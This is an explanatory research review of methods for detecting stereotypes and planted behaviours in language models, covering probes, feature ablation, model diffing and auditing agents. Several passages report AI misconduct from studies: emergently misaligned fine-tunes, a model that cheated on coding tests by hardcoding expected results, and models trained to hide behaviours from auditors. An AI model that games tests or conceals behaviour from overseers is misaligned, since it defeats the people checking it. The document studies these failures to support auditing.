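A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in noise. One control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, after which its accuracy on test data should be no better than chance. Another is to put closely related sentences either all in the training data or all in the test data, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a near-copy of a training sentence.

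Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained copy of the model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, did this for BERT and several similar models, using 396,347 online biographies. They measured both how accurately a probe predicted each person's gender and how easily it learned to do so. Ease of learning is measured by the number of bits needed to send someone the list of genders. Sending N genders takes N bits if the receiver can't predict them. If the sender transmits the list in blocks, and both sides train a probe on everything sent so far after each block, a good probe reduces the number of bits needed for later blocks. The total is small when the hidden states make gender easy to learn from few examples.

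In the trained models, gender became harder to extract through most of the layers, then easier again, and was easiest to extract at the last layer. At one point near the last layer, it was easier to extract from the untrained copy than from the trained model. An untrained network has learned no stereotypes, but it passes on some trace of which words the text contains, and biographies are full of words like "she" and "his". So a probe's success at that point would have been no evidence of anything the model had learned, and only the comparison with the untrained copy shows this.

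The statistical test also needs checking. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that a seemingly reasonable way of combining five repeated runs gave false positives 22 to 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. The runs used the same data, split differently each time, so they were not independent evidence.

### What a null result means

A probe that performs at chance may mean that the model does not encode the attribute, or that the test was too weak to detect it. Hai and Li's theory gives a way to tell which conclusion is justified. They measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random text from one group higher than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

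Most tests of bias probes use pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every sentence has an explicit marker. On such pairs, Hai and Li's probes reached an AUC of 1.000 for gender, race, religion and age in all six models tested (BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2). On a set of 300 sentences, of which only 30 per cent had a marker, the same models' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

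The drop follows from simple probability. Let α be the share of texts with a marker, and let g be the distance between the centres of the two groups of marked texts, measured relative to the spread within each group. The highest AUC any probe can reach is

AUC = α² · Φ(g/√2) + 2α(1−α) · Φ(g/(2√2)) + (1−α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term covers the case where both texts have a marker, the second the case where only one does, and the third the case where neither does and the probe can only guess. When g is large, both Φ terms are close to 1, so with α = 0.3 the formula gives 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The trained probes came slightly below that ceiling. Across the full range of α, the formula's typical error was 0.015.

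Any g above about 4 gives a nearly perfect AUC when every text has a marker, and the measured values ran from 8 to 40. A perfect score on marked pairs therefore can't show which of two models encodes gender more strongly. The value of g also depends on the wording of the sentences. For Qwen's gender probe, g fell from 8.3 on templated sentences to 2.8 on more natural paraphrases.

For a test to be informative, the best achievable AUC has to exceed 0.5 by enough to stand out from chance:

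AUC − 0.5 ≥ (z₁ + z₂) · √((n + 1)/(3n²))

Here n is the number of test sentences, split evenly between the groups, z₁ is 1.64 for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. With 300 sentences, the AUC must reach about 0.58. A separation of g = 0.3 is enough if every sentence has a marker, but g must be above 4 if only one in ten does. A null result is therefore good evidence against all but a very small separation when every sentence is marked, but when only one in ten is, the model could encode gender quite strongly and still produce a null result. Real probes are trained on limited data, so they need more marked text than this minimum, 2 to 2.5 times as much in Hai and Li's simulations.

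Using a more flexible probe does not improve a weak test. The ceiling applies to every classifier, and on the real models two kinds of nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear one, with median AUC losses of 0.068 and 0.015. Changing the layer may help more. In GPT-2 Small and BERT, the last layer was never the best one for the mixed text, and the best was often the first or second, so a null result at one layer does not rule out a signal at another. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that gender was most extractable at the last layer, but the difference probably comes from the texts and the way of measuring.

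Another problem with using unmarked sentences as a neutral baseline is that their hidden states can still reflect gender stereotypes. Hai and Li took 160 unmarked sentences about people in 16 professions and labelled each profession by whether men or women predominate in it. Their gender probe, trained only on marked sentences, separated the two kinds of profession with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. So the difference between "he" and "she" in the hidden states partly matches the difference between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. GPT-2 and BERT had no tuning after pretraining, so the association in those models must come from pretraining.

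A probe trained directly on the neutral sentences reached 1.000 in every model, and Hai and Li conclude that the models fully encode the occupational stereotype. This result is weaker evidence than the first because, although their method keeps each combination of profession and phrasing together, the same profession can appear in both the training and test data with different phrasing. With only 16 professions and hundreds of dimensions, a probe could succeed by recognising each profession, and might do as well if the professions had been grouped at random.

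The result with the marked-sentence probe matters more, because separating "he" from "she" only shows that a model represents what the words mean. Showing a stereotype requires sentences that leave gender open. A researcher who subtracts the average of such sentences as a gender-free baseline may therefore remove part of the stereotype the test is meant to find.

Even a well-designed probe measures the model only in its current state. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* that a model can pass both behavioural tests and a fixed probe, yet comply with harmful requests after a small change to its internal state.

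### Where a stereotype is readable and where it affects the answer

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods in the most detail. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, with stereotypes about age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. The Llama and Gemma names match the pretrained releases, so the stereotypes in those two models presumably come from pretraining, though the study did not test this.

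The questions came from MBBQ, a multilingual bias benchmark. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model is asked who was not comfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell, but Llama chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, Llama answered correctly in three languages but still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

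To find where the stereotype was readable, the team took questions that included the evidence needed to answer them and attached either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. They trained a probe at each layer to tell the two versions apart and scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is about 0.5 at chance here. Llama's score peaked at 0.845, at layer 15 of 32. Qwen, with 36 layers, peaked at 0.894 and Gemma, with 42, at 0.899, both within layers 21 to 23. Probe scores were highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation. Probes trained on random labels stayed at chance, and penalising large probe weights more heavily lowered the scores but didn't change the layer where they peaked. In OLMo-7B, a model centred on English, the peak score was 0.757 for English and averaged 0.556 for the other languages.

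These controls make it unlikely that the probes were fitting noise. However, the stereotyped answer was always wrong in this design, so the controls don't rule out that a probe could have done well partly by detecting that the answer contradicted the text.

The team then used attribution patching to find where the information influenced the output. This is a cheaper version of activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from the "clean" run into the "corrupted" one, and see how much the answer changes. Doing that for every layer takes a separate run each time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to work out how small changes would affect the result:

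effect of layer ℓ ≈ ∇m · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

Here m is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over its closest competitor, and the gradient ∇m measures how much m changes when each number in the corrupted run's hidden state changes slightly. In the two-dimensional example, if m is the log-odds of "she", the gradient is (1, 0.5). The nurse's hidden state minus the electrician's is (3, 1), so the estimated effect of replacing the electrician's with the nurse's is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. This equals the actual change in log-odds, from −2.0 to 1.5, because the example's output is a linear function of the hidden state. In a real model, the estimate is approximate because the later layers are nonlinear.

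Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared questions that included the evidence needed to answer them with questions that left it out. They also compared questions whose correct answers matched the stereotype with questions whose correct answers contradicted it. Influence was detectable from layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma and Qwen, and it grew towards the output, peaking at the final layer in all three models. Readability peaked earlier than influence, by 53 per cent of the model's depth in Llama, 48 in Gemma and 36 in Qwen.

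Some of that gap is expected, because a model computes its output directly from the last layer's hidden state. The earlier layers may still matter a good deal, since the last layer's contents come from them. But a developer who used a probe to choose where to intervene would pick a layer about a third to a half of the model's depth away from the one with the greatest measured influence.

In the last part of the study, the team examined individual features from sparse autoencoders. For each ambiguous question, they compared how active each feature was on the stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and on the alternative ("grandson"), and kept the features with the largest differences. Of the 139 Llama features that had published descriptions, 123 had one that matched the category of the questions used to find them. The gender features, for example, responded to pronouns, to nouns such as "women",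 or to family roles. These descriptions suggest that the method found features relevant to each category, but they don't show what a feature does to the output.

To test that, the team removed features one at a time. The autoencoder converts a hidden state into feature activations, the researchers set one of them to zero, and the autoencoder converts the result back:

h′ = Dec(Enc(h) ⊙ mask)

The mask is a list of ones with a zero in the position of the chosen feature. The effect was measured on SHADES, a separate stereotype benchmark, in English, Spanish and Dutch. A negative change means less bias.

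| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Tests in which bias fell | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope, English | 50 of 32,768 | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope, English | about 158 of 16,384 | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, multilingual | about 26,900 of 32,768 | −0.001 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama, multilingual | about 10,800 of 32,768 | 0.000 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

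Removing a feature often increased the measured bias. Removing Llama-Scope's disability features raised it by 0.280 on average, while removing Gemma-Scope's lowered it by 0.090. Some features that respond to a stereotype may help the model avoid it, which would explain the increases. Neither a feature's layer nor the word most closely aligned with it was a good predictor of whether removing it would raise or lower the bias.

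The number of significant reductions is also modest. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5 per cent of tests, so only the Llama-Scope figure is far above chance. The two multilingual autoencoders are hardly sparse, with a third or more of their features active at once, so removing one feature among thousands may change very little. The team warns that the autoencoders differ in several ways, so sparsity alone may not explain the results.

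Only 6 to 18 per cent of the features had a similar effect across languages (a standard deviation less than half the average size of the effect), and none did across social categories. A developer who finds that removing a feature reduces age stereotypes in English would have to test it again in Dutch, and would have little reason to expect it to reduce gender stereotypes.

### Measuring a model from the outside

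Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of most commercial models, so they infer associations from behaviour. One method is the Word Association Test, in which a model assigns words such as "home" and "work" to one of two names, such as Julia and Ben. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the share of each kind of word that the model assigned in line with the stereotype, adds the two shares and subtracts 1. A model that gave Julia 90 per cent of the home words and Ben 80 per cent of the work words would score 0.7, and one with no preference would score 0.

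These scores have some connection to how models behave on other tasks. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found stereotypical associations in all ten models tested, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. The test still measures associations that the model expresses, in response to a prompt unlike most that users write. It can reveal associations that ordinary prompts do not bring out, but it does not show how the model represents them.

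A newer method counts reasoning tokens, the units of intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Providers often report this count even when they hide the text. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) used the count in place of the reaction times in the Implicit Association Test. In the human version, people sort words and faces with two keys and are usually slower when a pairing that goes against a common association, such as Black faces with pleasant words, shares a key.

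Lee and Lai gave each model lists of names and words, followed by a rule. In one condition, the rule was to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family. The other condition reversed this. The model then had to categorise a single name, such as Steve. They repeated this with 20 phrasings across ten tests, three on race and three on gender, making 12,920 queries to each commercial model.

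In the 2025 preprint, four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B) used more reasoning tokens on most tests when the rule went against the usual association. For o3-mini the average increase was 53 per cent. The same thing happened when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the method detects learned associations whether or not they are harmful. All five were finished models, and the test doesn't show whether an association came from pretraining or later tuning.

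The fifth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the opposite on race and gender. It used about 67 more tokens to pair men with career than to pair them with family. Its reasoning text discussed bias in 88 per cent of cases, compared with less than 4 per cent for the other models whose reasoning was available, and sometimes named the Implicit Association Test. Lee and Lai think safety mechanisms probably caused the reversal. Their analysis doesn't fully support this, because Claude mentioned the test more often under the counter-stereotypical rule but used more tokens under the stereotypical one. Whatever the cause, a reversed or missing gap is poor evidence that a model lacks the stereotype.

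Refusals complicate the comparison too. Claude refused 21 per cent of the queries and o3-mini 6 per cent, nearly all of them on the race tests. About 84 per cent of Claude's refusals occurred under the stereotypical rule, while 85 per cent of o3-mini's occurred under the counter-stereotypical one. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they involved much longer reasoning. Including them widened o3-mini's racial gap.

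The meaning of the token counts is open to dispute. In the interview *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai describes them as the amount of effort a model spends on a response. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, argues that treating intermediate tokens as a record of thinking misleads researchers about how these models work. Counting tokens doesn't require trusting the content of the text, but treating length as effort is still an interpretation. A model might produce more text under the reversed rule because it checks an unusual instruction twice. That would still suggest that the model had learned the usual association, but not that it would apply the association to a real person.

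The human test has a similar problem. An analysis of 109,000 sessions suggests that people's scores depend more on deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations (reported in Dolan, 2026, *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world’s most widely used...*).

Researchers could test the token method against internal measurements in Qwen3-8B, which showed the gap on all ten of Lee and Lai's tests and is one of the models whose hidden states Tumurchuluun and colleagues analysed. If the gap on the gender tests comes from an encoded stereotype, ablating the gender direction should shrink it, and ablating random directions should not.

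## How can an unknown association be found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning?

A probe for gender needs texts labelled by gender, so somebody must already suspect that gender matters. Few people fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would have expected it to praise Nazis, so few would have built a probe for that. A developer who doesn't know what to probe for can instead compare the fine-tuned model with the base model and look for differences, which researchers call model diffing.

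Model diffing can find only associations that fine-tuning added, strengthened or weakened, because a stereotype that the base model already had and fine-tuning didn't change is equally present in both models. In nearly all the experiments below, researchers planted the association through fine-tuning, so they knew what the comparison should find. A developer who doesn't know the association in advance can use the comparison to find a candidate, then test it with paired sentences, probes and ablation, like any known association.

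### Ranking features by how much they change

Subtracting one model's hidden state from the other's gives thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made the difference readable with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on GPT-4o's hidden states at a middle layer, using a sample of the model's pretraining text, because they expected the concepts that govern generalisation to form in pretraining. The autoencoder learned 2.1 million features, each with its own direction in the space of hidden states. They then searched in four steps for the features behind emergent misalignment.

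1. They gave 44 prompts to the original GPT-4o and to versions fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice, and recorded how active each feature was. The prompts were ones that might bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
2. They ranked the features by the increase in activity, Δᵢ = (mean activity of feature i after fine-tuning) − (mean activity before), and kept the top 1,000.
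3. They steered the models with these features. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction dᵢ to the hidden state of every token while the model runs, so that h′ = h + c · dᵢ. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. The researchers kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, with c set so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
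4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represents.

The third step is necessary because a feature can become more active without affecting the answers. The ten features that passed it ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activity, so nine features rose more than any of them. The most influential was the 10th-ranked feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features that passed concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

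The features that became more active depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, so the features roughly indicated a model's behaviour as well as its training data.

The change in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The perfect separation is less surprising because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. In a more demanding test, they varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Their behavioural tests detected misalignment once 25 per cent of the health advice was bad, or 75 per cent of the code. The feature's activation rose substantially at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was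 still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on others.

It is hard to say whether the rise at 5 per cent is an early warning or a false alarm. A model can score zero on standard questions and still be harmful, as the poisonous fish recipes showed, and in the cheating model, the feature picked up something the main test missed. But nobody has shown that the models with 5 per cent bad data misbehaved anywhere. The rise is a good reason to inspect the training data, but a weak one for discarding the model.

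The researchers also knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for. They took the prompts for the first step from earlier work on emergent misalignment and designed the scoring in the third step to detect that behaviour. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone could plausibly read descriptions of a hundred features and notice a toxic one. A stereotype would be easier to miss, because a feature for nursing looks harmless even if fine-tuning has tied it more closely to women. Nobody can run the steering step until they have named a behaviour to score.

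Wang and colleagues add that their fine-tuning was brief, so an autoencoder trained on the original model still suited the fine-tuned ones. Longer training might produce concepts that this autoencoder has no feature for. One alternative is a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for both models and can identify features that only one model has. However, according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

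### Features that weaken

Ranking features by how much their activity rises leaves out those that become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) used the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the influential ones respond to explanations, practical advice or the answers in question-and-answer text, as one would expect in a model trained to be a helpful assistant.

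The feature whose activation fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is normally most active on the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring it by steering brought misaligned answers below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, and incoherent answers were also below 1 per cent.

Many of the weakened features made misaligned models behave when added back, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o did little to make it misbehave. The toxic persona feature worked in both directions, causing misbehavior when added and reducing it when subtracted. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the persona features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it. A developer who looked only at the features that fine-tuning strengthened would find the persona features but miss the weakened assistant features.

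### Reading the average shift on unrelated text

Training an autoencoder with millions of features is expensive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, proposed a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averages the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

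δⱼ = (1/N) · Σ [hⱼ(fine-tuned, x) − hⱼ(base, x)]

Here x is a passage, N is the number of passages, j is the token position, and the hidden states come from the middle layer. Suppose fine-tuning moves the hidden state by (2, 1) on a passage about football and by (2, −1) on one about the weather. The average is (2, 0). The part that depends on the passage cancels, leaving what fine-tuning adds regardless of the subject.

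The researchers translated this average into words in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to δⱼ and lists the most likely tokens. Patchscope inserts δⱼ into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which word the model produces next. The third method steers the fine-tuned model with δⱼ while it answers everyday requests. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments".

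They tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model. They then gave the results to an auditing agent, a copy of GPT-5, to work out what each model had been trained to do. Another model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad objective, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

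| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting alone | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent did more than twice as well as the baseline at identifying the broad objective and about 30 times as well on details, although the second ratio is high in large part because the baseline was close to zero. An agent could also identify the broad objective without finding the harm. For the emergently misaligned models, it could score a 2 by recognising that the training data was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. When the agent could not send prompts, it reliably detected bad data or odd behaviour in three of those six models.

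Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lies along the trace with the base model's value:

h′ = h(fine-tuned) + ((h(base) − h(fine-tuned)) · u)u

where u is δⱼ scaled to length 1. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, replacing almost any direction was disruptive, so the result for ordinary text was unclear.

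The explanation also implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the trace significantly. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was at most 2 in every setting. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The method is therefore much more useful for a model fine-tuned on one narrow subject than for finding a harmful pattern in a large, varied dataset.

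Unrelated text may not be the best input for comparing the two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on the secret-word game moved their hidden states roughly three to five times farther on prompts from the game than on neutral ones. An outside auditor may not know which prompts to use, but the developer who did the fine-tuning still has the training data and can run both models on it.

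### Comparing what the two models write

Many developers fine-tune a commercial model through its maker's service and never see its weights, so they can only compare outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 real user prompts to each pair of models. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the method then grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis. The researchers checked these hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A version that ran the answers through a sparse autoencoder in a separate model performed about as well but produced more literal hypotheses, such as heavier use of particular punctuation marks.

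For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method correctly reported that the model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the new answer pairs, but in all of those pairs the hypothesis identified the right model.

Both versions of the method failed on a second model, which had learned in fine-tuning to assume that its user was a woman. They detected shorter answers and occasional garbled text, which were real side effects of the training, but not the assumption. The researchers found that the assumption never appeared in the answers, and that few of the prompts gave the model a reason to mention the user's gender. Comparing these answers could not have revealed the association, even though the model had encoded it.

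Next-token scores contain more information than the text. Fine-tuning may make a word ten times as likely and still leave it too improbable to appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to every token v after the same ordinary text x:

Δᵥ(x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model

One method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position in a collection of texts. The tokens that appear most often in these lists roughly characterize the fine-tuning. This method beat the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of fine-tuning data to ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Mixing in ordinary text therefore hides the fine-tuning more from the Activation Difference Lens than from this method. On models with planted biases, a single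 pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

The fingerprint reflects incidental features of the training data as well as its subject. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, and grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents.

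| Method | Access to the models | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing written answers | Ability to prompt both | Varied prompts, and another language model to describe the differences |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores from both, for the whole vocabulary | Ordinary text |
| Activation Difference Lens | Weights of both | Ordinary text |
| Ranking autoencoder features | Weights of both | A sparse autoencoder for the base model, example prompts, and a way to score the behaviour when steering |

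Commercial services usually return few next-token scores, if any, so Diff Mining is mainly an option for open models. A developer who has the weights of both models can also compare them directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) scored comparisons of weights, hidden states and outputs on the same models with planted behaviours, and found that no single method detects everything.

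### Tests on less artificial models

Most of these results come from models that researchers trained only to have one quirk. A real harmful association is more likely to come from a small part of a large training run. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to measure how much this difference matters. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. In the most realistic method, they added the quirk to the preference data from the model's original post-training and repeated that stage with the changed data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk might be easier to find.

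The training method greatly affected how easily the quirk could be read from the hidden states, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. The most realistic models were often among the hardest to read. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also, on average, much harder to read than models trained on the quirk directly. One tool, an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe hidden states in words), led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent for those trained by imitation. Access to the base model generally helped.

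Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect here than in Minder and colleagues' experiments. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and had no effect in four. The two studies used different tools and quirks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that an association will always be hard to find after training on varied data or easy to find after training on narrow data.

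*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained further not to admit it. An auditing agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses at the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

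Tools that read or changed the hidden states did less well. They helped on some of the easier models, but on those with the strongest training against confession, the agent did about 4 percentage points worse with them than with chat alone. Sometimes the agent failed to use good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues applied these tools only to the fine-tuned model, so their results don't show how much a comparison with the base model would have added. They acknowledge that their models are still narrow fine-tunes, which may make them easier to audit than models that acquire a behaviour more diffusely.

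A newer tool works by training the model to describe its own changes. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one base model in hundreds of ways, each with a known result, and then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes every version report what it has learned. Preparing the adapter takes far more work than any comparison of two models, but it can then be attached to any later fine-tuned version of the same base model. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time, almost the same as with the best prompting tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' results.

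The adapter is also less effective at getting a model to report behaviours that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours. The model reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning added them after the adapter's training, but in 8 and 10 per cent when the base model had them throughout that training.

In the test closest to a harmful stereotype, from *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice clinical questions to give it one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. On average, about 1 per cent or fewer of the tokens from the Activation Difference Lens related to the planted bias, even when the researchers had mixed in no other data. This is probably because the bias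 applied only to some patients and the training included matched cases without it, so a constant shift on all text would not have helped the model.

An auditing agent did better when it could question the models and see ten of their answers. It found the racial bias most easily, then the gender bias, and the age bias least often. This order matches how often the models mentioned the bias when reasoning aloud before a biased answer (79 per cent of the time for race, 44 for gender and 9 for age). Tools that read the hidden states helped the agent find the racial bias. In one model with this bias, a variant of the logit lens showed "ethnicity" alongside "minimal" and "smaller", and the agent correctly concluded that the model was giving Asian patients too little medicine. On the age bias, steering the models towards honesty made the agent slightly worse. One steered model invented a prescription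 for lithium, and in one run the agent spent all its remaining effort on that false lead without testing the patient's age.

Changing the patient's age, sex or race and repeating the question would have exposed all three biases. The researchers kept only models that showed the bias in this kind of test. For gender, a model had to choose arthritis for at least 75 per cent of the women and at most 5 per cent of the matched men. A developer who can guess which traits might matter will probably learn more from such swaps than from a general comparison of the two models. The general comparison is most useful for associations that nobody thought to test.

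## Does safety tuning remove stereotypes or only their expression?

Safety tuning is the usual way to repair a model with a known stereotype, and it often improves the outputs. But Tam's comparison of two Llama models suggested that a political slant can remain in the hidden states even when ordinary prompts no longer elicit it. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern with gender and racial stereotypes. The models in these studies probably learned most of the stereotypes in pretraining.

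### The same sentences for outputs and hidden states

Earlier researchers often found little connection between the bias a model encodes and the bias it expresses. Bouchouchi and colleagues thought this might be because those studies used different prompts and definitions of bias to measure the two, so they measured both with the same sentences. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Each sentence paired a person of unstated gender ("My friend", "Someone I know") with one of 14 professions or 16 sports. Other sentences mentioned months, languages, diseases or colours as controls, because a measure of gender stereotypes should hardly change with the month a friend was born.

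Each model wrote 60 continuations per profession. A larger Llama model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral, based only on explicit signs such as pronouns. A profession's score, bias(e), is the number of female continuations minus the number of male ones, divided by 60.

A score can improve mainly because the model writes more neutral text. Llama scored −0.90 before safety tuning and −0.17 afterwards. Here is how that could happen, using invented counts for 60 continuations about an electrician. If 1 continuation is female, 55 are male and 4 are neutral, the score is (1 − 55)/60 = −0.90. If the counts become 4, 14 and 42, the score is (4 − 14)/60 = −0.17, but 14 of the 18 continuations that specify a gender still make the electrician a man.

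To get one figure for all the professions, the researchers measured how far each profession's score lies from the average score μ:

polarisation = average of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

With only two professions, a nurse at 0.80 and an electrician at −0.90, μ is −0.05 and the polarisation is 0.85/1.05 = 0.81. The measure covers only differences between professions, not a general preference for "he", so a model that described everyone as a man would score zero.

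For the hidden states, the researchers measured how widely the professions spread along the gender direction and divided this by the hidden states' average length, which tends to grow in later layers. They compared the result with those for 200 random directions, and counted gender as encoded if it fell outside the middle 95 per cent of the random results.

For the safety tuning, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for three passes over more than 12,000 examples, adapted from a dataset for reducing gender bias and from four standard bias tests. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following changed by about three percentage points at most, so the tuning did little damage to the models' other abilities.

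### What the tuning changed

On the short sentences, the tuning brought Llama's and Gemma's polarisation for professions and sports close to that of the control topics. Mistral improved less. For these prompts, the result roughly meets the standard of clean outputs.

The hidden states changed less. The spread between professions shrank in Llama but stayed above the random range, so the model still encoded gender differences between professions. Gender scores from the tuned model's hidden states were also about as good as those from the original model's at predicting which professions the original model had stereotyped. This is a rank correlation, so it shows that the old pattern was still there but not how strong it was. The correlation would be just as high if every association had shrunk by nine-tenths.

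The researchers then added an instruction to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time", and the stereotypes came back almost in full. They also ablated the gender direction to check whether the model was using the encoded association.

| Llama's continuations about professions | Polarisation |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.44 |
| Before tuning, gender direction ablated | 0.08 |
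| After tuning, with the 1950s instruction | 0.39 |
| After tuning, with the 1950s instruction and the gender direction ablated | 0.11 |

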